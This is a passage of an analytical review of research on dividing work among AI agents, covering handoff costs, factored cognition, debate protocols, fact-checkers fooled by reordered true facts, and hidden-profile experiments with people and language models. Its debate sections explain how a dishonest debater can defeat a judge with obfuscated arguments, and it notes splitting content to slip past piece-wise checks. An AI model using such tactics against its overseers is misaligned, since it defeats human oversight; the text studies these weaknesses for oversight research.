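*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* gives a short proof that the best possible single agent, given the full context, does at least as well as a team that splits the problem. The messages between agents are a function of the full context, so they can't contain more information about the answer than the context does. A single agent with the full context could in principle write the same messages to itself and answer from them. Real models aren't the best possible agents, though, and many of them get worse as their contexts fill.

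Anchan and Sen weigh that decline against the cost of handing over. They model a task as a chain of steps that must all succeed. The *attention tax* is the extra chance of failure at a step because the agent is carrying a long history. The *handoff tax* is the extra chance of failure from starting with a summary instead of the full history, after correcting for the difference in length. (They work with logarithms of success rates, but for small risks these are nearly the same as added percentage points.)

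Suppose an agent is checking a ledger, one transaction per step. Each transaction adds 400 tokens, which raise the failure rate of later steps by 0.2 percentage points. A fresh agent starts from a 300-token summary, which adds 0.15 points, and each handoff adds 2 points. By step 12, the single agent's history adds about 2.05 points more than the summary would, so from then on a handoff removes more risk than it adds. A system that hands off after every transaction has by then made ten handoffs that added more risk than they removed, so it has a lower total risk than a single agent only if the ledger has at least 22 transactions. On a long ledger, handing off every four or five transactions is less risky than handing off after each one.

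In general, splitting eventually does better than using a single agent if the attention tax a fresh agent avoids over its whole run is larger than the loss from one handoff. If accuracy doesn't fall with length, there is no attention tax, and the single agent does better at any length, which agrees with the proof above.

If several copies of an agent attempt the same task and vote, they eventually beat one agent that thinks for longer on the same total budget, provided the failures the copies share are rarer than the errors that remain however long one agent thinks. In one of Anchan and Sen's examples, a single attempt fails 16% of the time, and unlimited thinking lowers this to 8%. Voting lowers it to about 3% if a fifth of the failures are common to all copies, but only to about 13% if four-fifths are. Voting therefore helps little when splitting a problem has dropped an interaction, because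 copies that all lack the same fact will mostly fail together.

Anchan and Sen tested the first condition on a ledger task with gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model. Some transactions release an earlier hold or reverse an earlier payment but identify it only by number, so the agent needs the amount from 3 to 12 steps earlier. One system used a single growing conversation, and the other started a new agent every five transactions and gave it a short handoff note. The single agent's failure rate per step rose from 2.7% when its context was under 2,000 tokens to 71% when it was over 36,000.

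From the single agent's error rates and a separate set of handoff trials, they calculated that splitting should win from a depth of 10 transactions. They compared the systems on 100 ledgers at each of three depths:

| Transactions | Predicted success, single / split | Observed success, single / split | Final balance exactly right, single / split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46% / 61% | 50% / 69% | 49% / 64% |
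| 50 | 1% / 27% | 6% / 24% | 4% / 18% |
| 100 | 0% / 7% | 0% / 11% | 0% / 10% |

The predicted and observed columns leave out percentage fees, because one wrong balance makes every later fee wrong. Splitting did better at all three depths, by roughly the predicted margins. But every run was longer than 10 transactions, so the experiment doesn't show whether the single agent does better on shorter ledgers. The crossover is also uncertain, and its range of 6 to 27 includes the shallowest depth tested. The researchers settled the details of their analysis after finishing all the runs, which makes the close match somewhat less impressive.

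They estimate the handoff tax at about 3.5% per handoff, but the interval runs from a 10% gain to a 16% loss, so they can't show that handoffs do any harm in this task. The loss might be small because the instructions told each agent to write down the balance, every open hold and the last twelve transactions, which is exactly the information that later steps could need. The researchers could write these instructions because they had built the interactions into the task and knew how far back they reached. A lead agent that doesn't know what its subagents' work depends on can't do this, and its handoffs could lose much more.

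### Which tasks gain from several agents

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, took a broader and less theoretical approach. They ran 260 combinations of model, benchmark and team design, with the same tools and prompts and a matched computing budget. The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The designs were a single agent and four kinds of team:

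- In an *independent* team, three agents work separately and the system joins their outputs without comparing them.
- A *centralised* team has a lead agent and three subagents.
- In a *decentralised* team, three agents debate with one another.
- A *hybrid* team has a lead agent and also lets the subagents talk to each other.

The results varied enormously by task. The last column below gives the range across the four kinds of team, relative to the single agent's score:

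| Benchmark | Single agent's success | Change with a team |
|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent (financial analysis) | 35% | +57% to +81% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 32% | −35% to +9% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 63% | −11% to +6% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34% | −19% to +2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software fixes) | 52% | −15% to −2% |
| PlanCraft (crafting items in Minecraft) | 57% | −70% to −39% |

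The average change was −0.3%, but this average is nearly useless as a guide to any particular task. The large gain in finance came from questions that divide naturally, with one agent reading regulatory news, another reading company filings and a third assessing operations. In PlanCraft, a single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the item in three turns. The centralised team had one agent research the recipe and another check an inventory that everyone could already see, and it used its budget on messages. The losses in PlanCraft come mainly from needless coordination, so they are poor evidence about interactions between the parts of a problem. Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified contributed only 20 tasks each, too few for small differences to be reliable.

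The study puts "error amplification" at 17.2 for independent teams, 7.8 for decentralised, 5.1 for hybrid and 4.4 for centralised, where a single agent scores 1. These figures are estimates, from the logs, of the extra work that coordination failures cause, not of how many more answers were wrong. Measured by failed tasks, the amplification was only about 1.1 to 1.3. Averaged over all the benchmarks, independent teams failed 63% of the time and single agents 53%. In Kim and colleagues' regression, error amplification had no significant effect by itself, though it seemed to do more harm on tasks where single agents already did well.

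Their count of *context omissions* relates more directly to lost interactions. An omission occurs when an agent fails to use a fact or relationship that the work had already established. The rate was 15.8% to 25.2% at baseline, 24.1% in independent teams and 8.3% in centralised ones. Adding a lead agent that reads everyone's reports can lose information, but it can apparently also repair some omissions.

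Kim and colleagues also propose that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. They call this threshold their most robust result, but the evidence for it is weaker than that. The threshold depends on a regression term that combines the single agent's score with the number of agents, and this term is no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for similarity among results on the same benchmark. Teams can still help stronger models, too. On web research, the best team raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 36% to 50%, though it raised GPT-5.2's only from 45% to 48%.

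### Where the models disagree

All of this work assumes that each handoff loses something, so splitting helps only if a single agent would have lost more. In both models that calculate an optimum, the best split has few handoffs, with two or three tiers in one model and several steps per agent in the other. The models differ on whether smaller contexts can recover what a large one loses.

Splitting raised Llama's score on key lookup from 0.15 to 1.00, although Rong He's yield formula implies that small contexts can't help. The formula assumes that survival falls smoothly as findings accumulate, but Llama's accuracy on this task was perfect up to 32,000 tokens and then collapsed. A more general version of the yield model allows for such a sudden drop. If an agent keeps nearly everything up to some group size, the best design uses groups of about that size, and splitting can raise the yield.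 Whether small contexts help therefore depends on how suddenly a model's accuracy declines, which developers can measure for their own model and task.

The estimated loss from a handoff also differs widely, from 3.5% in the ledger experiment to 43% per summary in the yield model. The two figures measure different things, and the tasks differ in how well their information compresses. A ledger's history reduces to a balance and a few recent amounts, much as one thermometer reading can stand for a room in Simon's building. A research question may need dozens of separate findings, and a short report has to leave some out.

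The PlanCraft and ledger results also appear to conflict. Kim and colleagues attribute the losses in PlanCraft to steps that depend on one another in sequence, but the ledger's steps do too, and there splitting did better. Length is a likely explanation. A PlanCraft task can take three turns, so a fresh context has almost no attention tax to save, while the ledgers took 20 to 100 steps. The ledger agents also passed on everything the next agent needed. Sequential dependence is therefore not enough reason to keep a long task with one agent, if whoever writes the handoff knows what the later steps depend on.

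## Experiments in factored cognition and step-by-step checking

In the ledger experiment, every new agent knew which task it was continuing, and its handoff note contained nearly everything it could need. Factored cognition deliberately removes most of that context, so the people or models doing the small pieces of work don't know what the pieces are for.

### Why anyone would want this

Ought's *Factored Cognition*, a project page from the non-profit that ran many of the early experiments, describes a thought experiment. Someone with a computer and 15 minutes can answer many questions, but probably not one about a branch of physics they have never heard of. Suppose this person could delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of themselves, who each have 15 minutes of working time but return their answers instantly. If every copy can also delegate to 100 more, three levels of copies supply about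 a million quarter-hours of work. The hypothesis is that this tree of workers could solve very hard problems, even though nobody in it works for more than 15 minutes or sees the whole problem.

Factored cognition matters for overseeing AI because developers might use it to train a model to reason. Recording what a person does with a small question in 15 minutes is much easier than recording how they think about a problem for a year. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed training a model to imitate people on small tasks, giving people copies of that model as assistants, and training the next model on what they achieve together. In principle, the resulting system would reason in small written steps, and a person could read and approve each one.

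This only works if hard problems can be divided into such steps, and if people who each see one step can tell whether the whole argument is sound. Ought ran experiments on both conditions.

### Ten minutes per programmer

In late 2018, Ought had 103 volunteer programmers work on mathematical puzzles in relay. Each player spent ten minutes on a puzzle and then passed the code and a shared document of notes to someone who had seen none of it. A single player would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle. The volunteers started 40 puzzles, spent 48 hours on them in total, and solved four.

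Each puzzle got an average of 72 minutes of work, which means many got about as much as one person would have needed. But the time was unevenly spread, the players had no practice at working this way, and Ought never properly compared them with people working alone. It concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient than one person working alone.

The longest chain had 41 players and made good progress, but one wrong line of code remained at the end. To find it, a player had to understand both what the puzzle required and what the program did, and ten minutes wasn't enough. One player recalled opening ten pages of notes with no clear next step. The same player made the most progress when an earlier player had left a job that didn't require understanding the full puzzle, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

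### One step of an argument

In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) turned from solving problems to checking arguments. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false. The expert then built the best case for the claim, using subclaims supported by short quotes from the review. A second expert added quotes meant to undermine each step.

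Each judge saw one step, without the review, and estimated how likely the step's conclusion was, given the evidence shown. Some judged whether the quotes supported a subclaim, and others judged whether the subclaims, if true, supported the main claim. The method accepted a claim only if every step passed. Ought analysed 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones, with about four steps each and at least four judges per step.

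The judges did no better than chance without any evidence. When they had evidence, the result depended heavily on how Ought combined their estimates. Under the strictest rule, which rejected a step if almost any judge put it below 23%, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and only one of the 25 false ones. But Ought chose that rule after seeing the data. Under a more natural rule, which required roughly three-quarters of the judges to put a step above 50%, the method accepted 12 true claims and nine false ones, so 28 of its 49 verdicts were correct, barely better than chance.

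Ought examined each error and found that in eight of the nine false claims the judges accepted, they had overlooked missing evidence, and in eight the individual steps were too complicated. One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotes called them "kids" and "brats", which sounds like teenagers. Elsewhere the review made clear that they were immature adults, one of them a college graduate. But this evidence was scattered over perhaps 5,000 characters, and a rebuttal quote could have only 200. Like agents that each see only part of a problem, the judges saw the quotes without the evidence that changed their meaning.

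Another false claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's *political statement* had spread around the world despite a ban in China. One subclaim was about the film's politics, and another was about the reviewer's excitement that the film was spreading. Together they seem to prove the claim, but the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. A judge saw all the subclaims together and still missed the gap between them. The second expert couldn't point it out because the rules allowed only quotes, and a quote can't show that something is absent.

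True claims were rejected for similar reasons. One review praises a film by spending a paragraph on the petty humiliations its heroine suffers. The paragraph is favourable as a whole, though hardly any of its sentences are favourable on their own. Ought traced six of the 12 wrongly rejected claims to indirect or ambiguous evidence of this kind. Mistakes by the experts who wrote the arguments also played a large part in eight of the 12.

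It isn't clear how many of these errors came from the splitting. Ought reported no verdicts from ordinary participants who had read the whole review, which would have been the natural baseline. The closest substitute is a simpler version of each argument, in which one judge saw the main claim with all its quotes. Judges did about as well with that version as with the divided one, but it also contained less evidence.

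Ought planned to try deeper trees and longer texts, but its project page lists no later experiment with human judges. The newest entries, from 2022, are a software library and a tutorial for building such trees out of language models. The tutorial, also titled *Factored Cognition*, presents the approach as a way to supervise a model's reasoning as well as its final answers.

### Subquestions in separate contexts

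Language models made the experiments much cheaper. The research group EleutherAI tested GPT-3, a 2020 model, on nested arithmetic such as (9 + (1 − 3) × 7) × 6. When GPT-3 wrote out the intermediate steps, it got 66% of the simplest problems right, compared with 15% when it answered directly. With three levels of nesting, the figures fell to 17% and 2%. Splitting helped at every depth, but one wrong step was enough to make the answer wrong, and deeper problems had more steps.

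Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, came closer to Ought's original idea. They wanted a model's written reasoning to be *faithful*, meaning that it reflects how the model really reached its answer. Otherwise, a person who checks the reasoning isn't checking what produced the answer. They gave an early version of Claude 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four collections and compared three ways of reasoning. The model either thought step by step as usual, wrote and answered subquestions in one context, or answered each subquestion in a fresh context without the original question and usually without the other answers. A final step combined the answers.

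The researchers measured faithfulness in several ways. In one test, they planted a mistake in the model's reasoning and checked whether the final answer changed, as it should if the model relies on what it wrote. In another, the user suggested a wrong answer. The model never mentioned the suggestion in its reasoning, so any drop in accuracy was a sign that the suggestion had influenced its answers without a reader of the reasoning being able to see it.

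| Method | Accuracy | Answers changed by a planted mistake | Accuracy lost to a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, after worked examples | 79.7% | – | 16.6 points |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 86.0% | 9.6% | 21.3 points |
| Subquestions in one context | 85.6% | 28.7% | 29.1 points |
| Subquestions in separate contexts | 81.8% | 33.6% | 9.2 points |

The main difference between the two subquestion methods is whether the model answers each subquestion in isolation. Writing subquestions barely reduced accuracy, but answering them separately reduced it by 3.8 points. Isolation also cut the damage from a user's wrong suggestion by two-thirds, since a subquestion about when a band formed doesn't include the user's opinion. Both effects occur because the model answers each subquestion without the surrounding context.

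Greater reliance on the written steps also has a drawback. A model that changes its answer after a mistake is planted in those steps has failed to detect the mistake, and a lead agent that accepts its subagents' reports without checking them has the same weakness.

Some of the lost accuracy came from badly written subquestions that made no sense without the original question. The model sometimes repeated them unchanged and again got no answer. Anthropic's engineers had the same problem with their briefs, and better briefs might fix it. But the questions were also easy to split. Answering "Was the band The Shins formed before the band Paramore?" requires comparing two dates, and anyone can see that beforehand. The 3.8 points are therefore a poor guide to problems whose parts interact unexpectedly, and they come from a single model that is now more than three years old.

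### An error that nobody can find

In Ought's experiment, the rebuttal quotes were the only help the judges got from anyone who knew the whole review in deciding where to look. *Debate*, a method Geoffrey Irving and others proposed in 2018, adds more of that help. Two AI systems argue about an answer. One of them, the critic, picks a weak subclaim, then a weak part of that subclaim, and so on until a person can settle what is left. For example, a dispute over a large code change might narrow down to which version of a library the company runs. Because the critic has seen all the code, debate can catch an interaction the critic knows about, even though the judge sees only one small piece.

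In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) tested debate on physics problems with human debaters and judges, and found a way for the dishonest side to win. The easiest example comes from arithmetic, where a quick test can show that a large number isn't prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater who says the number is prime can divide all the possible factors into ranges and claim that each range contains no actual factor. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but would have to factor the number to say which.

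Barnes and Christiano also give a recipe in formal logic for defending any false claim F:

1. Pick a statement A that both debaters think is as likely to be true as false. Argue that A is true, and that A implies F. If A is false, the first step is wrong. If A is true, the second is wrong, because F is false. So exactly one step is wrong, and neither debater knows which.
2. Defend each step in the same way, using a new statement of the same kind. There are now four steps, still with exactly one error.
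3. Keep going. After ten rounds there are 1,024 steps, and a judge who checks one at random finds the error about 0.1% of the time.

Barnes and Christiano call this an *obfuscated argument*. The critic can honestly say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong. A dishonest critic can say the same about a long argument that is correct, and the judge can't easily tell the two situations apart. They built obfuscated arguments for every physics question they were studying. The correct arguments were long too. Two of them had 20 or 30 steps when less than half finished, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a step to side with the honest debater.

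They concluded that people can trust an argument checked this way only if it's short enough for a random search to find a flaw, or robust enough that a few flaws wouldn't overturn it. The same applies to a tree of factored questions when the model can't answer some of them.

An obfuscated argument contains a false step, so it is not quite an interaction as defined here. Someone who checked every step properly would find the false one, whereas checking the cache and the bulk update separately would never reveal the wrong price. In both cases, nearly every piece passes its check but the conclusion is wrong.

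### Rewarding honest doubt

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) responded by dropping the requirement that the critic find the error. One AI, the *prover*, gives an answer and splits the case for it into subclaims. Another, the *estimator*, gives the probability that each subclaim is true. The prover then picks a subclaim to split next and argues that its probability is too high or too low. In each round, the prover earns a reward if the estimator's probabilities for the new subclaims are inconsistent with the earlier probability for the subclaim that was split, in the direction the prover predicted. In the last round, a human judgement replaces the estimator's new probabilities.

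Suppose the prover offers ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither side knows which. The estimator can give each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever one the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only ten points and the prover earns little. If the prover tries the same trick one level down, the error shrinks to about one point. The old rules required the critic to find the false subclaim, but here the estimator only has to state its uncertainty honestly.

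Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any prover, there is an estimator that limits a dishonest prover's average reward while using only moderately more computation. An honest prover can be sure of a reward under two further conditions: it can correctly answer every subclaim that might come up, and *stability* holds. Stability limits how much small doubts about the subclaims can add up. If each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρ × ε of being wrong, for some modest number ρ.

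For example, suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug found that it works, and the claim is that most studies did. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the claim, so ρ is 4. But if a claim needs all ten of its subclaims, any single error overturns it, and ρ is 10. The number of debates needed to get a useful training signal grows like ρ raised to the power of the number of levels in the debate. With five levels, that is about 1,000 debates when ρ is 4 and 100,000 when ρ is 10. Picking among ten subclaims at random would also take about 100,000 debates, so a ρ of 10 leaves no advantage over random picking.

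Many claims about combined work are unstable in this way. The program with the price cache, for example, goes wrong after a single exception to its rule. In such cases the protocol tends to reject a correct argument rather than accept a wrong one. That is the safer error, but a reviewer that rejects most correct programs isn't much use. The protocol works best where independent evidence accumulates, as in the drug example.

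Interactions also increase the computation the estimator needs. It can't rate the subclaims one at a time, because two might each be plausible but incompatible with each other. Instead, it has to assign a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims. The bound on its computation includes a factor of 2^(3*q*) for *q* subclaims, which is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten.

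The first version of the theorem contained an error in how it defined stability. Three of the paper's co-authors found and fixed it, and the corrected text dates from July 2026. The proof shows that a good estimator exists but not how to train one, because the procedure that constructs it needs the correct answers. In the first full attempt to train language models this way, on multiple-choice questions about long texts, the training did not achieve what the theory predicts. The researchers attributed this to a mismatch between the theorem's assumptions and how training changes a model, and doubted that scale alone would fix it.

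Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) announced the protocol on the AI Alignment Forum in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, and Barnes replied there. Barnes admired the mathematics but didn't think it should change many minds about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. The original difficulty was to tell long honest arguments from long dishonest ones, and a protocol that rejects both doesn't do that. This seems right, although it is still useful to know that the dishonest side can't benefit. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, say that a safety argument based on debate would need a solution to obfuscated arguments.

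### True statements, false story

A text can mislead even when every statement in it is true. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) built a test from such texts in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*. In their example, Mike is violent towards Amy, Amy leaves him, and then she goes out with John. A second version reports the same events but puts the outing first, so the outing seems to have provoked the violence.

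They had GPT-4o mini split each of 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes into events, shuffle the events, and write them up as a smooth story in the new order. Each summary got four false versions, from heavily to barely shuffled. In a sample of 200, human annotators agreed that nearly all kept the original events but changed the meaning.

Automatic fact-checkers then scored the true and false versions against the source. The results below show how often a checker would rate a true summary above a false one, so 50% is guessing:

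| Checker | What it judges | Average | Heavily shuffled | Barely shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactScore, using GPT-4o mini | One fact at a time | 50.5% | 50.9% | 49.7% |
| AlignScore | One sentence at a time | 56.6% | 56.5% | 56.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | The whole text | 64.2% | 68.8% | 58.6% |

FactScore and the whole-text check use the same model on the same summaries, so comparing them comes close to isolating what splitting loses. When the model checked one fact at a time, it did no better than chance. This is roughly what the example of the two bits would suggest, because an isolated fact carries almost no information about the order of events. A stronger model wouldn't do much better on isolated facts, but it probably would on the whole text, where GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, still made many mistakes.

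Zheng and colleagues put a misleading order into every false version, so these rates apply only when such an order is present. Outside such tests, people can also deliberately split things up to get them past checks that look only at the parts.

Zheng and colleagues' checker, DoveScore, verifies the facts and the order of events separately. It beat the existing piece-by-piece methods by more than 8%. Barnes and Christiano had made a similar repair to debate. Their dishonest debaters would make several correct claims with a misleading overall implication, and the honest side could challenge only one claim at a time. So they added a question to every round about which answer the claims support when taken together, and let the honest side challenge that instead. Both repairs explicitly check the combination. DoveScore checks only one known kind of interaction, the order of events, so a text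 that misled by leaving something out could still pass. The debate question is more general, but it relies on a debater who notices the problem and can explain it.

### Were these fair tests?

Defenders of factored cognition can reasonably say that the human experiments were too small to count against it. Andreas Stuhlmüller, Ought's chief executive, acknowledged that Ought's early experiments were small and used people who already knew the research behind them. Factored cognition is meant to use enormous trees of subquestions, with models doing most of the work and reusing successful strategies. A four-step argument is a weak test of that, and nobody at Ought expected a few volunteers to solve problems that normally take months of study.

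This defence can excuse almost any failure, because the tree could always have been bigger. Critics also point out that people have long experience of dividing up work. Assembly lines and competitive markets show that some problems split very well, but a general method of oversight needs nearly every subproblem to split, and one important exception could defeat it. Ought's results aren't enough to tell which view is right. The failures had identifiable causes, such as quotes that were too short and steps that were too complicated, and some of those look fixable.

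The evidence on obfuscated arguments is also weaker than its influence suggests. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws in the physics arguments, they were told that nobody had tested this systematically. Barnes later thought it plausible that the honest debaters had used the wrong tactics and could have built stronger arguments from independent lines of evidence. But Irving considers most later experiments on supervising AI "too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem", so their failure to find it is only weak evidence that it is absent. Barnes would like experiments to use well-trained judges who spend substantial time on each question, and to require that the method be right almost always. A method could meet the easier standard of beating a baseline by a few points and still miss a rare flaw that matters.

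The experiments with language models are fairer in one respect, because they compare split and unsplit versions of the same task with the same model. But two of Radhakrishnan and colleagues' four question sets were chosen because they suit decomposition, while Zheng and colleagues designed their tasks so that checking the pieces would fail. The losses, 3.8 points of accuracy in the first study and nearly all ability to tell true from false in the second, therefore reflect the choice of tasks more than the effect of splitting in general.

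## Controlled experiments with facts divided among agents

The judges in Ought's argument-checking experiment never talked to one another. Psychologists have tested since the 1980s whether conversation helps people combine what each of them knows, and the results are poor, even though it should be able to help, because someone who knows half of an interaction can tell the others.

### Groups of people

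Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked students in groups of four to choose the best of three invented candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points, four bad and four neutral. B and C each had four good points, four bad and eight neutral. In some groups, every member read everything. In the others, each member read all of A's bad points but only two of the good ones, a different two for each member. The researchers split up B's and C's bad points in a similar way, either to make B look best to everyone or to make half the group prefer B and the other half C. Together, the members of each group still had all the facts, and the instructions warned that other members might know different things.

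| What members read | Preferred A before discussion | Preferred A after discussion | Groups that chose A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 67% | 85% | 83% |
| Divided facts, favouring B | 25% | 20% | 24% |
| Divided facts, favouring B or C | 21% | 17% | 12% |

Discussion slightly reduced support for A in the groups that most needed to discover its merits. Only seven of the 38 groups with divided facts chose A, and all seven began with at least two members who preferred it.

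Part of Stasser and Titus's explanation is probability. If each of the four members has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact that all four know has a 76% chance of coming up, compared with 30% for a fact that only one knows. People also tend to argue for the candidate they already prefer, which in these groups usually meant repeating what everyone had read. After the discussion, the students remembered more of the winner's good points than before, but hardly any more of the bad points that could have changed their minds.

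Later studies found similar results. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* reports that a meta-analysis of 65 studies by Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) found groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision with a hidden profile than when everyone had all the facts. Larger groups talked for longer, but they spent more of the discussion on facts everyone knew. In the experiment described in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, groups with financial incentives and identical goals still chose the worse option most of the time.

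Most of these failures are dropped interactions, because the members who held the important facts didn't mention them. But people can also fail when they have all the facts. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt gave people part of the information about a hiring decision, then a written discussion in which all the facts came out. Hardly anyone solved the problem. Since all the facts were available, the interaction was unrecognised rather than dropped, apparently because people judged the new facts by how well they fitted a preference they had already formed.

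### Groups of language models

HiddenBench, the benchmark by Li and colleagues, puts language models in the same position. In one task, four agents must choose where to evacuate a village. West City is across a bridge, East Town is through a tunnel, and North Hill has a driveway and walking trails. All four agents know that West City and East Town are ready for evacuees and that a mudslide has blocked the trails to North Hill. Each agent also has one fact that the others lack:

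- The river is just below the bridge.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A massive fire has blocked the truck.

The river and the dam together mean the bridge will probably flood. The truck and the fire together mean the tunnel is probably blocked. This leaves the driveway to North Hill, the option that looked worst to every agent at the start.

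Li and colleagues ran 65 tasks like this on 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta. After discussion, the agents chose correctly 30.1% of the time on average, compared with 80.7% for a single agent with all the facts. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.1% in groups and 98.1% alone. Discussion did not improve GPT-5 Nano's accuracy. Weaker groups often settled on an answer before anyone had shared the decisive facts, with messages like "I agree—let's choose East Town". Agents running Gemini 2.5 Pro were more likely to remark that a fact was new to them and to ask for more facts.

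Nearly all of the loss in accuracy comes from facts that the agents don't share. When Li and colleagues made every agent disclose everything it knew in its first message, GPT-4.1's accuracy on 18 of the tasks rose from 3.7% to 92.6%, so the agents could combine the facts once they had them.

The setup probably makes agents look worse at sharing than they would be in a normal research system. The prompt limited each message to one or two sentences and, unlike Stasser and Titus's instructions, did not warn that others might have different information. A subagent writing a report has more room and is usually asked for its findings. Hidden profiles are also designed to mislead. Ordinary work may contain interactions that don't mislead in this way, and a team that starts with no favourite might find them more easily.

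Li and colleagues also report that larger groups do worse. With GPT-4.1, accuracy after discussion was 51% for groups of three, 32% for four, 18% for five, 28% for six and 2% for seven. Some decline is almost inevitable, because the instructions for generating the tasks require every hidden fact to matter. If each agent has an 80% chance of sharing its fact, a group of three shares all its facts 51% of the time, but a group of seven does so only 21% of the time. The observed 2% is much lower, but it comes from only five tasks, newly written for groups of that size, which may have been harder.

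### A much better score

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports a similar test in which groups of four Claude agents chose between two options in scenarios such as hiring, investment and buying property, with 400 trials per model. A majority of the agents chose the better option in about 85% of trials with Claude Mythos 5, but in only 17% to 36% with the other Claude models. Single agents with all the facts chose it nearly every time.

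The lower scores are about as bad as guessing. Four agents who each tossed a coin would give the better option at least three votes 31% of the time. A score of 17% is below that, which suggests that the shared facts misled the group and that discussion didn't correct the error.

The jump to 85% is good evidence that failure to pool facts isn't a fixed limit of language models. It also complicates Li and colleagues' finding that neither a model's size nor its accuracy with full information reliably predicts how well it does in a group. Anthropic found that group performance rose with general capability, though one model was so far ahead of the rest that the pattern looks more like a jump than a steady rise. The 85% isn't directly comparable with Gemini 2.5 Pro's 67.1%, because Anthropic's tasks had two options and HiddenBench's have at least three.

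Even Mythos 5 scored about 15 points lower when the facts were divided among agents. Anthropic doesn't report how often agents kept a fact to themselves and how often they shared it but failed to persuade the others, so we can't tell dropped interactions from unrecognised ones.

Another Anthropic experiment comes closer to testing recognition alone. An agent made a series of decisions, such as which route to take, using only reports from four scripted scouts. One scout sometimes lied, but the reports partly overlapped, so the agent could catch the liar by comparing them. Nobody told the agent that a source might be unreliable. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. Stronger models are apparently better at noticing contradictions between reports they already have, as well as at getting facts shared.

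### Conflicting figures in separate documents

Subagents in a research system usually return separate reports instead of holding a discussion. *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of that arrangement. The researchers used 11 tasks from Harvey LAB, a collection of long legal assignments. In these tasks, an agent reads a directory of documents about a business deal and reports any warning signs. The researchers changed a recurring number in some documents but not others, so that two documents might, for example, give different revenue for the same company and year. They planted 73 of these conflicts, five to seven per task.

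The agents got the ordinary instructions, with no hint about the conflicts. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, then graded their reports. A report passed on a given conflict if it flagged the discrepancy and compared the two figures accurately. GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 each did every task twice under three arrangements, with the same budget in dollars:

- With a *single agent*, one agent reads the documents and writes the report.
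- With *optional delegation*, a lead agent can read documents itself, start subagents, and give several of them the same documents.
- With *required delegation*, each subagent reads its own set of documents, and the lead agent can't open any of them.

This gave 438 cases per arrangement. Zhang and colleagues recorded what every agent read and sent, and then checked how far each pair of conflicting figures got:

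| Arrangement | Agents read both figures | Subagents reported both | Both reached the lead agent | Report flagged the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 50.2% | – | 50.2% | 16.2% |
| Optional delegation | 62.8% | 12.8% | 54.8% | 24.2% |
| Required delegation | 68.7% | 24.4% | 24.4% | 13.2% |

When delegation was required, agents found more of the evidence, but most of it did not reach the lead agents. The subagents together read both figures in 301 cases, but the lead agents received both in only 107 and flagged 58. Single agents read both figures in only 220 cases, but they reported their findings without a handoff and flagged 71.

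Most of these losses are dropped interactions, since a revenue figure looks unremarkable to a subagent that hasn't seen the other document. When a different subagent had read each figure, the subagents' reports left out at least one figure 73.2% of the time. They included both in the other 26.8% of cases, not far from the 33% that Rong He's estimates implied for two independent halves. But even a subagent that had read both figures, and so could have seen the conflict, left out at least one 50.5% of the time.

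Single agents also failed to notice many pairs, leaving at least 149 of their 220 unflagged. The measurements record only that the agent had read both figures at some point, so in some pairs the two may have been far apart in a long run, or no longer in the agent's context when it wrote the report.

The overall drop from 71 flagged conflicts to 58 is small enough to be chance, and it didn't happen with every model:

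| Model | Single agent read both | Single agent flagged | Optional delegation flagged | Required delegation read both | Required delegation flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 69.9% | 15.8% | 23.3% | 78.8% | 10.3% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 59.6% | 17.1% | 19.2% | 61.6% | 11.6% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 21.2% | 15.8% | 30.1% | 65.8% | 17.8% |

Working alone, Haiku read both figures in only about a fifth of cases, but it flagged roughly three-quarters of the pairs it read. The GPT models read far more pairs but flagged only about a quarter of them. Delegation mainly increases how much the agents read, so it could help Haiku much more. For the GPT models, required delegation added little reading and introduced a handoff in which figures could be lost.

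### One report or two

Zhang and colleagues' strongest evidence about splitting comes from comparing the same conflicts under different arrangements. They grouped the cases by who had supplied the two figures under required delegation, and then checked how single agents running the same models had done on exactly those cases:

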